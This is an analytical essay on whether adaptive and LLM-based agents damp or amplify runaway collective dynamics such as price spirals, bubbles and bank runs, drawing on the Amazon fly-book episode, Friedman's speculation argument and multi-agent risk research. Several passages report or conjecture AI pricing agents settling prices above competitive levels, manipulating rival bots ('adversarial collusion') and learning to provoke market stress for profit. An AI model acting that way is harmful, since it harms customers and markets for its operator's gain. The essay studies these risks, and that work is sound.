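# Do adaptive AI agents dampen or amplify runaway collective behaviour?

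## How collective behaviour runs away, and what it means for an agent to adapt

Collective behaviour runs away when many agents react to one another in ways that enlarge a small disturbance instead of absorbing it. Investors who buy because a price has risen push it higher. Depositors who queue because others are queuing can empty a sound bank. Simple computer programs also produce runaways when they react to one another. Companies now hand pricing and trading to software that learns from its results or reasons in words, and people disagree about whether this makes runaways smaller or larger. Some expect capable agents to see a runaway coming and stop it. Others expect them to compete harder and to profit from the instability where they can. There is also a case that the rules governing how agents interact matter more than how clever the agents are.

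In April 2011, two booksellers on Amazon produced an unusually clear example of runaway behaviour, which the biologist Michael Eisen described in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. His laboratory wanted a spare copy of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. Eisen kept reloading the page and worked out how the two sellers priced the new copies. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

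The two factors multiply to about 1.268, so each full round raised both prices by about 27%, doubling them roughly every three rounds. It took eight rounds to get from the $3,536,675.57 that Eisen saw on his second day to the peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. Nobody recorded the starting price, but from $135 the same two rules would reach the peak in about 51 rounds, or about seven weeks at one round a day.

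Neither rule looks unreasonable on its own. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than any other seller. Eisen guessed that bordeebook had no copy, counted on its better customer ratings to win an order, and set its price high enough to cover the cost of then buying the book elsewhere.

### The growth factor

The general form of the booksellers' arithmetic is

x(t+1) = k x(t)

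where x is the distance of a price (or a queue, or the load on a network) from its resting level, t counts rounds, and k is the growth factor. If the size of k is below 1, a disturbance shrinks every round. If it is above 1, the disturbance grows, slowly at first and then very fast. A negative k throws the price from one side of the resting level to the other. The booksellers' resting level was zero, since their rules did nothing but multiply: there was no positive price at which both bots would have stayed put. Had bordeebook's multiplier been below about 1.0017, the same pair would have crept down towards nothing.

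Exact price matching gives a k of 1, so a price change neither grows nor fades. Former Amazon employees described an example to the Wall Street Journal, as reported by GeekWire. Amazon would match a discount at a shop such as Target, and other shops would follow. When Target ended its sale, Amazon and the others stayed at the low price because they were still matching each other.

A feedback loop underlies k. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a feedback loop as a cycle in which a system's output returns as part of its input, which can amplify or dampen what the system does. Feedback is positive when agents respond to a deviation in ways that increase or sustain it, and negative when their responses counteract it. Speculation is the standard example of positive feedback, because people who expect a higher price buy, and their buying raises the price. Farming is the standard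 example of negative feedback, because growers who expect a high price plant more, and the larger harvest lowers the price.

The fundamental value of an asset is what it is worth based only on its expected future payments, such as a share's dividends. A bubble is a sustained rise in the price well above that value, though the threshold for "well above" varies between experiments. The fly book was a runaway but hardly a bubble, since there is no sign that anyone bought it at that price.

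A laboratory market shows how much k depends on what the agents do. In *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025) reused a design that Heemeijer and colleagues had used with human subjects. Six participants only forecast the next price, and their average forecast determines it. In the positive-feedback version, the price is 20/21 × (average forecast + 3), plus a little noise. In the negative-feedback version, it is 20/21 × (123 − average forecast), plus noise. Both versions have an equilibrium price of 60, which represents fundamental value.

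If all six are fundamentalists, who expect the price to return to fundamental value, they always forecast 60, so k is zero and a disturbance disappears in one round. If all six are naive and forecast the last price they saw, k is 20/21 in the positive market, and a gap takes 14 rounds to halve. In the negative market k is −20/21, so the gap shrinks just as slowly, but the price switches between above and below 60 each round.

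Now suppose all six are trend followers, who forecast the next price by adding the last change to the last price. Because this forecast uses two past prices, a single multiplier no longer describes every step, but the long-run factor by which swings grow or shrink each round plays the same role as k. In the positive-feedback market its size is about 0.976, so the swings fade. In the negative-feedback market it is about 2.3, so the swings more than double every round until the price hits whatever limit the market has. The sign of the feedback therefore doesn't determine by itself whether prices run away.

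The market's equation stayed the same in each version, so the changes in k came from the forecasting rule. An adaptive agent changes its behaviour in response to results or to what it infers about others, whereas a fixed-rule agent applies the same formula whatever happens. An adaptive agent can therefore raise or lower k while a disturbance is under way. In the laboratory bubbles that Hüsler, Sornette and Hommes (2012) analysed in *Super-exponential bubbles in lab experiments*, prices tended to grow faster than exponentially, which means that k was rising.

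### What different agents can notice

Here, an agent "notices" a runaway if its action depends on something that differs between a runaway and an ordinary day.

By that test, profnath's bot noticed nothing, because its only input was a rival's price and it treated $35 and $20 million alike. Eisen remarked that the bots had no built-in "sanity check". Such a check doesn't require learning. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) points out that many commercial repricing tools let a seller set a minimum and a maximum price. Either seller could have ended the spiral by entering a maximum of $200 in their bot's settings, but then the seller, not the bot, would have anticipated the problem.

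Trial-and-error learners can do more. The usual one in pricing research is Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how well each action pays in each situation. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, set out the procedure. The program holds a table with a row for every situation and a column for every price it may charge. It picks a price, usually the one with the best estimate and now and then a random one, observes its profit, and revises one cell:

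new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the next situation)

Here α sets how fast new results displace old ones, and δ sets how much future profit counts. According to *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026), the program needs no information or hypothesis about how its surroundings will respond. This makes the method appealing but also limits it. A Q-learner in bordeebook's place could learn from the missing profit that absurd prices earn nothing, but it would not learn that a rival's formula was the cause.

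What an agent can notice also depends on what its designer counts as a "situation". The pricing programs in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022) observe only the last period's prices. An agent built this way can see that a price is high, but not that it has been rising for weeks.

Learning is also slow. Calvano and colleagues report that it typically takes hundreds of thousands of repetitions to complete, although prices start to move much earlier. At the booksellers' rate of one round a day, 100,000 repetitions would take more than 270 years, whereas the whole spiral took seven weeks. Faster repricing does not help much, because it speeds up the runaway as well as the learning. In practice, such a program would have to learn beforehand in simulation, and would have learned only about the kinds of trouble that the simulation contained.

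LLM agents, whose decisions come from a large language model reasoning over a text description of the situation, start with far more information. In the experiments by Fish and colleagues, each pricing agent received its costs, the last 100 periods of both firms' prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself in the previous period. A steady 27% rise would be easy to see in that record. The model also has general knowledge from its training, so it can write about a danger that has not yet occurred in its market.

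In these experiments, the agents' written plans expressed worry about the opposite danger, that prices would spiral down. Out of 88,419 sentences of plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. When the researchers reset runs to an earlier point and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the agent set higher prices, so the written worry affected what it did. Most of this work used GPT-4, but the main pricing result held with the much newer GPT-5.2.

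However, the agents' foresight benefited sellers at customers' expense, because prices stabilised above the competitive level. The experiments also do not test for a price spiral like the fly book's, because the instructions discouraged prices above a ceiling.

### Noticing, wanting to stop and being able to stop

The claim that agents will stop a runaway combines three separate claims: that they will notice it, have a private reason to oppose it, and be able to reverse it. The fly book illustrates the differences between these rather well.

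Eisen noticed the pattern within two days. He was amused, and then, by his own account, he and the people he talked to began thinking about how to exploit being able to predict the prices. Profnath had a reason to stop, because it presumably owned a book that nobody would buy for millions. If Eisen guessed right, Bordeebook had less reason to stop, since it had no copy to sell and its mark-up would cover the cost of buying one at any price.

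Either seller was able to act alone, because k was the product of two numbers and each seller controlled one of them. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, but this reset only x and left k unchanged. *Amazon's $24m book* (The Daily Parker, 2011) reports that bordeebook was asking $977 again by 23 April. Profnath's listing had apparently gone by then, so it is unclear what bordeebook's bot was following, but The Scholarly Kitchen (2011) also said that the problem seemed to be repeating itself.

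A runaway becomes harder for one agent to stop as the crowd grows. In the six-person forecasting market, one fundamentalist among five naive forecasters cuts k from 0.95 to 0.79, and a gap then halves in three rounds instead of 14. One among a thousand changes k by less than a thousandth. In a market where the average forecast sets the price and k is 1.27, as it was for the booksellers, participants with more than a fifth of the total weight would have to hold to fundamental value before the growth stopped. One agent among many could not stop it, even if it recognised the runaway.

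A smarter bot in profnath's place might have worked out what a buyer would pay, charged that, and sold the book, which would have ended the spiral. But a bot that had inferred bordeebook's formula would also have known that its only rival for a new copy would always charge 27% more than it did. It could then have raised its price to the most that buyers of new copies would pay and kept it there without being undercut. Rocher, Tournier and de Montjoye, in *Adversarial Competition and Collusion in Algorithmic Markets*, call this kind of strategy "adversarial collusion", in which one firm manipulates other sellers through the pricing algorithms they use.

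The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2023) alleges that Amazon did this on a large scale. According to its complaint, a tool called Project Nessie predicted whether the shop with the lowest price for a product would follow an increase by Amazon, and raised prices where that was likely. Amazon allegedly thought the risk worth taking if rivals followed at least 20% of the time, and by its own calculations made over $1 billion in extra profit from 2016 through 2018. An Amazon spokesman, however, told GeekWire that Nessie was meant to stop price matching from driving prices unsustainably low, that it didn't work as intended, and that the company scrapped it.

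No court has settled which account is right. Amazon has asked the judge to throw out the Nessie claims (Riley, 2026, *Amazon Seeks To Nix 'Project Nessie' Claims From FTC Suit*), and the trial is due in 2027 (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Says Amazon Can't Cut Delivery From Antitrust Trial*). But both accounts could describe a tool with the same skill, because a program that can predict how matching bots will respond can either lift them out of a downward spiral or lead them up to a price that suits its owner.

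### Smaller than what, and by which measure

Adaptive agents dampen a disturbance if it is smaller or shorter than it would be with fixed-rule agents in the same setting, and amplify it if it is larger or longer. The comparison therefore needs a stated baseline. Almost any learning seller would look stabilising compared with the two actual bots, but it might well look destabilising compared with the same bots with a $200 maximum.

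It also needs a stated measure. Take the positive-feedback forecasting market again, leave out the noise, and let a single shock lift the price from 60 to 70. The equations then give these paths:

| All six forecasters are | Highest price | First round back at 60 or below | Lowest price afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamentalists | 70 | 1 | 60 |
| Naive | 70 | never quite; within 1 of it after 48 rounds | just above 60 |
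| Trend followers | almost 100 | 14 | 32 |

The trend followers produce a much higher peak than the naive forecasters, turning a rise of 10 into one of nearly 40, even though their long-run k is below 1. They also produce more variance, with squared deviations that add up to about 21 times the naive forecasters' total. But they shorten the episode, if it is measured by how long the price stays above fundamental value, because their price falls straight through 60 on its way to 32.

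The bot that exploits bordeebook keeps its price far below the $23.7 million peak that the two simple bots reached, and its price varies little. But it can hold that price for as long as the rival keeps following, whereas the simple bots' spiral ended when prices became so absurd that somebody stepped in.

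## The case for dampening: profitable speculation should steady prices

Milton Friedman's essay *The Case for Flexible Exchange Rates* (1953) makes the classic argument that shrewd, profit-seeking agents stop runaways. At the time, most economists wanted governments to fix the price of their currencies. One worry about letting currencies float was that speculators would make their prices swing more widely, as Ragnar Nurkse had argued in 1944. Friedman replied that this was "largely equivalent to saying that speculators lose money". To widen the swings, speculators must on average buy when the price is high and sell when it is low, which loses them money. Speculators who make money must be doing the opposite, so their buying raises low prices and their selling lowers high ones.

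Tavlas (2023), in *The Case for Flexible Exchange Rates in 1953 and 1969*, points out that Friedman gave no empirical evidence for his case. But the claim about speculators is mostly a logical argument, so we can still check it.

### The proof in the simplest case

Let p*(t) be the price in round t without speculators, and let s(t) be the speculators' net purchases, negative when they sell. Let b be the market's depth, the number of units it takes to move the price by $1. The price with speculators is then

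p(t) = p*(t) + s(t)/b

Suppose also that the speculators sell everything they buy, so that s(t) sums to zero over the T rounds. Otherwise, they could count unsold goods as a success. Lien (1984), in *Speculation and Price Stability Under Uncertainty*, credits this condition to Lester Telser, who answered one of Friedman's critics in 1959.

Their profit is what they receive minus what they pay:

Π = −Σ p(t)s(t) = −Σ p*(t)s(t) − Σ s(t)²/b

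Because purchases and sales cancel, the average price stays the same. Writing out the squared deviations from that average, and using the profit equation to replace Σ p*(t)s(t), gives

new variance = old variance − 2Π/(bT) − Σ s(t)²/(b²T)

If Π is positive, both subtracted terms are positive, so the variance must fall, as Friedman claimed. The equation also implies that larger profits guarantee a larger fall.

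For example, let the price without speculators be $10 and then $14, with b = 1. A speculator buys one unit in the first round and sells it in the second. The prices become $11 and $13, the speculator makes $2, and the variance falls from 4 to 1.

One unit is also the most profitable amount for a speculator with no competitors, because buying q units earns q(4 − 2q). A lone profit-seeker therefore leaves half the gap open. Lien finds the same for a monopolist facing random demand, whose best strategy moves each price halfway to the average and cuts the variance to a quarter. Competitors would trade away the remaining $2 gap, until both prices were $12. By this argument, many clever traders steady prices more than one does.

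Speculation can steady prices even when it loses money. A speculator who buys three units moves the prices to $13 and $11 and loses $6, but the variance is still only 1. The speculator would have to buy more than four units, and lose more than $16, to make this market less stable than it was.

### Driving out the losers, and reasoning back from the end

The proof shows that destabilising speculators lose money, but Friedman's conclusion also depends on them leaving the market. The Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research's *Two Views of Speculation in Financial Markets* (2010) calls this his "Darwinian" model, in which traders who keep losing run out of money or get fired, while those who keep winning have more to trade with. Nobody has to understand the market or care about stability for this to work. A firm does the selecting when it switches off its losing bots.

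But selection takes time. A strategy that loses 1% of its capital each month takes almost six years to lose half of it, and the whole fly-book spiral took about seven weeks. Owners also have to recognise a bad strategy. A trader who has bought all the way up a bubble shows a paper profit until it is time to sell, whereas in the proof, only completed trades count. Selection also works only if new losers don't keep replacing the old ones.

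Profit in the proof also means the combined profit of all speculators. A shrewd trader can make money from a foolish one while the two together lose money and destabilise the price. The Tokyo Foundation's *An Inconvenient Truth about Financial Markets* (2010) argues that Friedman implicitly had in mind a market like that for apples or cabbages, where speculators buy from producers and sell to consumers. In financial markets, speculators spend much of their time trading with each other.

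Backward induction, or reasoning back from a known end, supports Friedman's conclusion without relying on anyone going broke. Suppose everybody knows that a share will pay $60 after round 15 and nothing else. In round 15, nobody will pay more than $60 for it. A buyer in round 14 can therefore get at most $60 by holding or reselling, and won't pay more than that either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so a bubble never starts.

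This requires a final date and a known final value, neither of which a currency has. It also requires each trader to be confident that the others will reason the same way, that the others are confident of this too, and so on for as many steps as there are rounds. Suppose that in round 10 a trader sees an even chance of reselling the share at $80 in the next round, and can otherwise count on $60. The share is then worth $70 to that trader, even if the trader knows that its fundamental value is $60.

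### When other traders react to past prices

The proof assumes that speculators don't affect p*(t). Their orders move the price in the current round but don't change what anyone else wants to buy in the next one. William Baumol's 1957 counterexample dropped this assumption. It is the most important assumption for runaways, because they consist of people reacting to recent price changes.

A small market with invented numbers shows how much depends on it. Without speculators, the price goes through a four-round cycle of $10, $12, $14 and $12. Part of this movement comes from ordinary supply and demand. The rest comes from trend followers, whose orders in each round move the price by 80% of its last change, in the same direction. The depth b is 5, so buying five units raises the price by $1. Now a speculator arrives who buys 17 units in the first round of every cycle and sells them in the third.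 Once the market has settled into its new rhythm, it looks like this:

| Round of the cycle | Price without the speculator | Speculator's trade | Price with the speculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | buys 17 | $11 |
| 2 | $12 | none | $16 |
| 3 | $14 | sells 17 | $13 |
| 4 | $12 | none | $8 |

The speculator pays $11, receives $13 and makes $34 in every cycle. For someone who trades in these two rounds, 17 units is the most profitable amount to trade. The speculator buys below the average price of $12 and sells above it, as Friedman said a successful speculator must. But the price now swings between $8 and $16, and its variance has risen from 2 to 8.5.

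This happens because the speculator's purchase makes the price rise in round 1, when it used to fall. The followers, who used to sell in round 2, now buy and push the price well past its old peak. The speculator's sale in round 3 then starts them selling. Telser's condition doesn't prevent this, since the speculator sells everything each time.

A good reply on Friedman's behalf is that trend followers are speculators too. Their losses rise from $32 to $136 a cycle when the newcomer arrives. Together, they and the newcomer lose $102, so the proof works again. Hart and Kreps (1986) make a related objection in *Price Destabilizing Speculation*. They consider the counterexamples of the 1950s and 1960s inconclusive because each needs either a few speculators large enough to influence the price or other traders with irrational expectations.

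I think this reply succeeds as a defence of the theorem, but it puts all the weight on selection.

Profitable speculation steadies prices only if trend followers go broke before they do much damage and nobody replaces them. Until then, a profit-seeking trader has no reason to calm them down. *Is Rational Speculation in the Presence of Positive Feedback Traders Destabilizing* (Arnold and Brunner, 2012) re-examines a model by De Long and colleagues in which rational speculators destabilise prices by trading ahead of such followers.

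According to Howitt (1979), in *The Role of Speculation in Competitive Price-Dynamics*, Nicholas Kaldor showed in 1939 that the steadying effect of speculation depends partly on how strongly the expected price responds to the current one. Fundamentalists and trend followers differ in this response.

### When the market's depth changes

The proof also uses the same b in every round and for orders of every size. Michael Farrell worked out in 1966 how much this assumption matters. *Profitable Speculation and Linear Excess Demand* (1984), also by Lien, found mistakes in Farrell's proofs, repaired them and confirmed the results. With only two rounds, Friedman's claim holds for any continuous, downward-sloping demand curve, provided demand does not depend on past prices. The speculators then make one purchase and one equal sale, so they profit only if they narrow the gap between the two prices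 without reversing it. With three or more rounds, the claim holds in general only if demand is a straight line. Otherwise, speculators can make a large profit on some trades and lose part of it on others that make prices less steady.

Even with straight lines, profitable speculation can make prices less stable if the slope, b, varies. In an example from Lien's paper on uncertainty, b is 1 or 9 with equal probability. The speculators trade in the right direction on average, but the size of their orders contains random errors. They make money, but the variance of the price rises from 1 to about 1.26. An error of e units costs them e²/b and adds e²/b² to the variance. They earn most of their profit when the market is deep (b = 9), but their errors add nearly all of the extra variance when it is thin (b = 1).

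Hart and Kreps removed the features that had made the older counterexamples easy to dismiss. Their speculators are rational, competitive and equally well informed, and the consumers have rational expectations too. A crop of 100 units of a commodity arrives each round. Consumers normally pay $10 a unit for up to 100 units, but the price drops to $9 if they have to buy 130. In one round out of a hundred, strong demand raises the price to $1,000. A warning sign always appears in the round before, but nine warnings out of ten are false.

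Speculators can store up to 50 units, and get back three for every five they put in. When they see a warning, they buy 50 units for $500, which doesn't move the $10 price. After one warning in ten, they sell the surviving 30 units for $30,000. Otherwise they usually sell them to consumers who don't need them, which lowers the price to $9 in about 8% of all rounds. Without speculators, the price would never go below $10. It peaks at $1,000 with or without them.

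Hart and Kreps admit that they "cooked" the example. In it, speculators can buy without moving the price, but they push it down when they dump their stocks. With more ordinary demand curves, storage would also lower the peaks. Unstable prices are not necessarily bad either, since consumers in the example gain when the price occasionally falls to $9. Still, the pattern of rumour, hoarding and disappointment is familiar, and Hart and Kreps suggest that it could explain price swings with no visible cause.

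The example also poses a problem for the selection argument. Buying on a warning brings in about $3,250 on average for every $500 spent, but it loses money nine times out of ten. A speculator who correctly buys on every warning has a 35% chance of losing on all of the first ten trades. An owner who judged strategies by their recent results might well switch this one off.

Better forecasting doesn't reliably stop speculation from destabilising prices. Hart and Kreps show that speculation can be destabilising even when speculators know future demand perfectly for any fixed number of rounds ahead and nothing beyond that. They can prove that it is stabilising when demand is independent from round to round and speculators know nothing about its future, or when speculators can see very far ahead. Even then, they prove only that speculation doesn't push the lowest price any lower. Between these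 extremes, more foresight can make prices less stable.

### When new traders blur the price

Friedman compares a market with speculators to one without. Stein (1987), in *Informational Externalities and Welfare-Reducing Speculation*, asks what happens when more speculators join. A low wheat price may come from a temporary glut or from a lasting increase in supply, and storing wheat is profitable only in the first case. The existing traders can observe the temporary part of the supply change directly, and they infer the lasting part from the price.

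New traders now enter through a futures market. If they know the lasting part exactly, they steady the price. They also steady it if they have no information of their own, because the existing traders can predict what they will do and allow for it. Problems arise when the newcomers' information contains an error. Their orders carry the error into the price, so the existing traders can no longer tell what a low price means. The existing traders then make new mistakes and become more cautious.

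In Stein's example, the existing traders are few and averse to risk, but almost certain about the next price, so they keep it very steady. Many newcomers with noisy information then drive them nearly out of the market. If the three sources of confusion each have a variance of 1, the variance of the price change can rise from about 0.02 to about 0.33 under his formulas. Everyone is rational and makes the best use of the available information. The assumption that newcomers leave everyone else's demand unchanged fails here because the other traders use the price as a source of information.

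### AI agents as better speculators

The modern version of Friedman's argument replaces the human speculator with AI agents. People sell at the bottom because they are frightened and buy at the top because their neighbours are getting rich. An AI agent has no savings of its own to fear losing, and it can calculate fundamental value in moments for thousands of assets at once. It should therefore notice a mispricing earlier and trade against it more consistently. Competition among many such agents should also close the half of the gap between price and fundamental value that a single trader would leave open. Economists at the Federal Reserve have found that language models are less inclined than people to follow the crowd in a laboratory trading task, which is consistent with this argument.

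The case for dampening is strongest for an asset with a known final payment, in a deep market with few trend followers. There, an agent that can calculate the asset's value has a starting point for backward induction, and an agent that stays calm avoids one common reason for trading at a loss. But an agent's calm doesn't stop other traders from reacting to past prices. The speculator who widened the four-round cycle did so without panicking, and a more capable agent would find that strategy sooner.

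An agent that is good at valuation does not necessarily steady the market either, since Stein's newcomers also know something useful. Stein notes that their errors might cancel out if each did separate research, but not if many of them followed the same investment adviser. A thousand trading agents built on one language model would be in much the same position as that adviser's clients.

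## The case for amplification, and the view that structure decides

Friedman's proof assumes that other people's behaviour stays fixed while the speculators trade. The case for amplification allows everyone's behaviour to change at once. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Lewis Hammond and 43 co-authors, makes this case most fully in its section on destabilising dynamics.

They treat a group of agents as a dynamical system, a set of quantities that change over time according to equations. When strategies are fixed, these quantities are the agents' actions and the state of their surroundings. When agents adapt, their strategies change too, as if the two booksellers had kept adjusting their multipliers in response to each other. A system with more interacting quantities has more ways to become unstable.

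### How learning agents can unsettle each other

Hammond and colleagues illustrate feedback loops with the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US shares lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. They stress that competition pushes firms towards trading programs that act much faster than the people overseeing them. They also note that, according to later studies, high-frequency programs didn't cause the crash but contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances. The crash therefore provides evidence about fast traders, but little evidence about whether learning makes things worse.

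Their evidence on cycles does concern learning. A single Q-learner will find the best strategy under modest conditions, but several together may cycle between strategies, because each one's best strategy depends on what the others are currently doing. This can happen even where the right strategy is simple. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so bidding what the item is worth to you is best whatever the others do. Yet Paes Leme and colleagues, whose work the report cites, showed that automated bidders may never settle on that strategy.

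Learning can also produce chaos, in which tiny differences at the start grow into large ones. In some models, chaos becomes typical as the number of agents increases. In others, a small change in how often agents experiment suddenly alters which resting points exist and which are stable. Agents that learn also keep changing the environment in which the others learned. For example, a negotiating program trained against too narrow a range of opponents could be badly overconfident when it meets a new one.

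Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that much of this is theory. Most of the work they draw on studies small, abstract games with simple learning programs, and in February 2025 they knew of no chaotic dynamics in frontier AI systems. The Cooperative AI Foundation wrote in *New Report*, its announcement of their work, that "the majority of these dynamics have not yet emerged". That statement covers every risk in the report, including collusion and security failures. Hammond and colleagues also acknowledge that they almost entirely neglect the benefits of having many agents interact. Their catalogue shows how amplification could happen, but not whether it outweighs dampening.

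The economist Jon Danielsson (2024) uses a game-theoretic model to argue that AI makes financial crises faster and more severe by amplifying existing weaknesses, such as heavy borrowing. One cause he lists is superior information processing. The case for dampening relies on the same ability, but a better-informed agent will run sooner if everyone is going to run. Another cause is that one agent's sale can make selling more attractive to the next.

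### Arms races, exploitation and unpredictability

People who expect amplification often merge three claims: that adaptation starts arms races, that capable agents exploit instability instead of ending it, and that adapting populations are harder to predict. Each could be true without the others, and different evidence would refute each.

Agents that learn against each other may enter an arms race, in which they keep finding each other's weaknesses and all have to improve. Developers already use this process on purpose. AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, improved by playing against itself. An arms race among trading firms could lead them to spend more on ever faster and more aggressive programs.

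But a race doesn't have to escalate without limit. Lewis Fry Richardson's classic model of military arms races has the same arithmetic as the booksellers' spiral. Suppose each of two firms raises its spending by 80% of its rival's last increase. If one firm spends an extra $1 million, each response is smaller than the last, and that firm's own total increase levels off at about $2.8 million. If the figure is 110% instead, spending grows without limit. A race to spot mispricings could even steady prices, as proponents of the dampening view expect.

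Competition also doesn't always select for aggression. In an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024), which Hammond and colleagues describe, language models played a repeated cooperation game over many generations, and later agents could inherit successful strategies. Claude populations kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. GPT-4 populations started at around 70% and declined, and Gemini populations often stayed below 60%. The models are old now, but all three faced the same selection pressure.

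To refute the claim about arms races, researchers would have to let agents adapt to each other for a long time and find both that their effort levels off and that disturbances are no larger than among fixed-rule agents. The first finding alone wouldn't be enough, because effort could level off in a very unstable market.

The second claim is about incentives. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), as quoted by Treasury Today, warns that models might learn that market stress gives them more chances to profit, and might then act to make stress more likely. This is a conjecture about future systems. The Bank didn't think autonomous AI trading models were in widespread use at the time.

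The weak version of this claim is hard to deny, because the speculator who widened the four-round price cycle made money by doing so. How often this happens is still an open question. A fair test would replace one fixed-rule trader with a capable agent, leave the others alone, and measure the agent's profit and the size of the price swings. If more capable agents consistently earned more while making the swings smaller, across many kinds of market, the general claim would be wrong.

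Unpredictability is a different problem from amplification. The fly book's price ran away, yet Eisen could predict every step. A process can also be unpredictable without running away. The formula x(t+1) = 4x(t)(1 − x(t)) involves no learning, and x always stays between 0 and 1, but two starting values that differ by 0.0001 typically give completely different results within about 15 rounds.

The Bank of England reasonably worries that complex models that keep changing are harder for firms to understand and manage. To test whether adaptation is to blame, researchers could run the same market many times with adaptive and non-adaptive agents and try to forecast the later rounds from the earlier ones. If the forecasts are equally accurate for both, the claim that adaptation is to blame fails.

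### When the setting matters more than the agent

The third view is that the effects of intelligence and adaptation depend on the type of feedback, the mix and design of the agents, and the amount of spare capacity. A more capable agent may dampen a disturbance in one setting and amplify it in another.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of shopping agents that switch their users to whichever insurer or energy supplier is cheapest. The sudden demand leads that company to raise its price, so all the agents leave for the next one.

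The cycle comes from agents switching at the same time, as an invented example shows. Two suppliers share 1,000 households equally. Each charges $90 a month plus two cents per customer, so both charge $100. Then one briefly offers a $1 discount. If all the rival's customers are switched to it at once, its price rises to $110 and the rival's falls to $90. The next month all the agents switch to the rival, and the prices swap. This repeats every month, so a brief $1 discount has produced a permanent $20 gap. With equally clever agents, but only a random tenth of them comparing prices each month, the gap never exceeds $2 and settles at about $1.

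These agents aren't adaptive, though. They apply the same formula every month and always end up paying $110, while a household that never switched would pay about $100 on average. An agent that learned from its bills would eventually stop switching, and if half of them did, the gap would halve. So the danger here comes from many agents reacting in unison, and learning might reduce it.

Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, separates reacting from learning more carefully. His agents choose whether to break a rule. Breaking it brings a gain a, but an authority may impose a punishment C. The probability of punishment, p, rises with the share of rule-breakers, x, which the authority sees only after a delay Δ:

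dx/dt = x(1 − x)[a − C p(x(t − Δ))]

This is negative feedback, because more rule-breaking leads to more punishment. Without a delay, x returns after a small disturbance to the level where the expected punishment cancels the gain. With a delay, a small deviation u from that level follows

du/dt = −b u(t − Δ)

where b measures how hard the authority's response pushes back. The deviation dies out only if bΔ is less than π/2, or about 1.57. Above that, punishment arrives after the agents have already changed course, and the share of rule-breakers keeps swinging.

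For instance, let a be 0.5 and C be 1, and let the authority turn from lenient to strict around a share of one half. The longest safe delay is then about 2.5 time units if the sharpness of the authority's response is 10, and about 1.3 if it is 20, so an authority that responds more sharply also has to respond sooner.

Itkin then simulated 240 agents on a network. He counted a run as a "runaway" if the share of rule-breakers swung past a threshold.

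| Type of agent | Without a delay | With a long delay |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy, ignores the authority | no runaways | no runaways |
| Reactive, follows a simple threshold rule without memory | every run stable | 96% runaways once the delay reaches 8 steps |
| Q-learner | about 42% of runs stable | 66% runaways at 20 steps |

Itkin concludes that reacting to old signals causes the instability, and that learning partly protects against it because the learners' estimates still reflect past punishment. In his results, however, the learners are more stable than the reactive agents when the delay is long but much less stable when there is no delay, and they are less stable than agents that ignore the authority in both cases. This is only one stylised simulation, but in it, whether learning increases or reduces stability depends on the delay and on which agents the learners are compared with,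 as the structural view predicts.

Other researchers emphasise different parts of the setting. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that LLM agents follow trends when feedback is positive, but found no clear trend-following when it is negative. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) considers a smart electricity grid where herding, contrarian and manipulative agents interact, and where some of the resulting dynamics feed bubbles while others counteract them. The mix of agents also matters in *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026), which found that advanced language models adapt to trend followers and can add to volatility. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) argues that the ratio of capacity to population decides whether sophistication helps. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik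 and colleagues, 2026) found that Q-learners and language models behave very differently as investors in the same fund.

The weakness of this view is that "it depends" can explain any result after the fact. It becomes useful when someone names the deciding factor in advance and predicts the direction of the effect, as Johnson does with capacity. It would be wrong if more capable agents always dampened disturbances, or always amplified them, whatever the feedback, mix and capacity. Counting agent design as "structure" also stretches the word, since design is a property of the agents themselves.

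### What people claim for dampening

Hardly anyone defends dampening as a universal law about AI. Friedman was writing about currency speculators, and the nearest statements about AI are cautious.

In AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* (2024), Katja Grace and two co-authors raise the counterargument that advanced AI could also make destructive dynamics less harmful, and that "it is not obvious that this is a smaller effect". One of their examples is that better information about who is ahead can slow an arms race, because competitors race hardest when they are unsure who will win.

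In a paper on AI, the Bank of England accepts that the technology could help prices reflect new information faster and more accurately. According to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Warns of Higher Market Volatility From AI-Driven Trading*, the Bank also accepts in that paper that better risk management and more personalised investment strategies could reduce herding, though its main warning is that similar models could increase it. PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability* reports that a year later the Bank was still working with other countries' authorities on ways to simulate how AI traders might amplify market stress.

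### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to five questions:

1. Can an agent that recognises a runaway afford to oppose it? The case for dampening needs informed agents with enough money and time to wait for the turn. An agent can be right about fundamental value and still go broke first.
2. Does joining a runaway, or making it worse, pay better than opposing it? If so, greater skill at predicting other agents will make the problem worse.
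3. When all the agents adapt to one another, does their behaviour settle down? Even if it does, they could settle into a regular cycle of large swings.
4. Do experience and capability help? Agents that have been through one crash may avoid the next, or they may only learn to leave slightly earlier. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), larger language models overloaded a shared resource more often than smaller ones did, although the runs differed in other ways too.
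5. Does caution that protects one agent also protect the group? Bank runs suggest that it may not.

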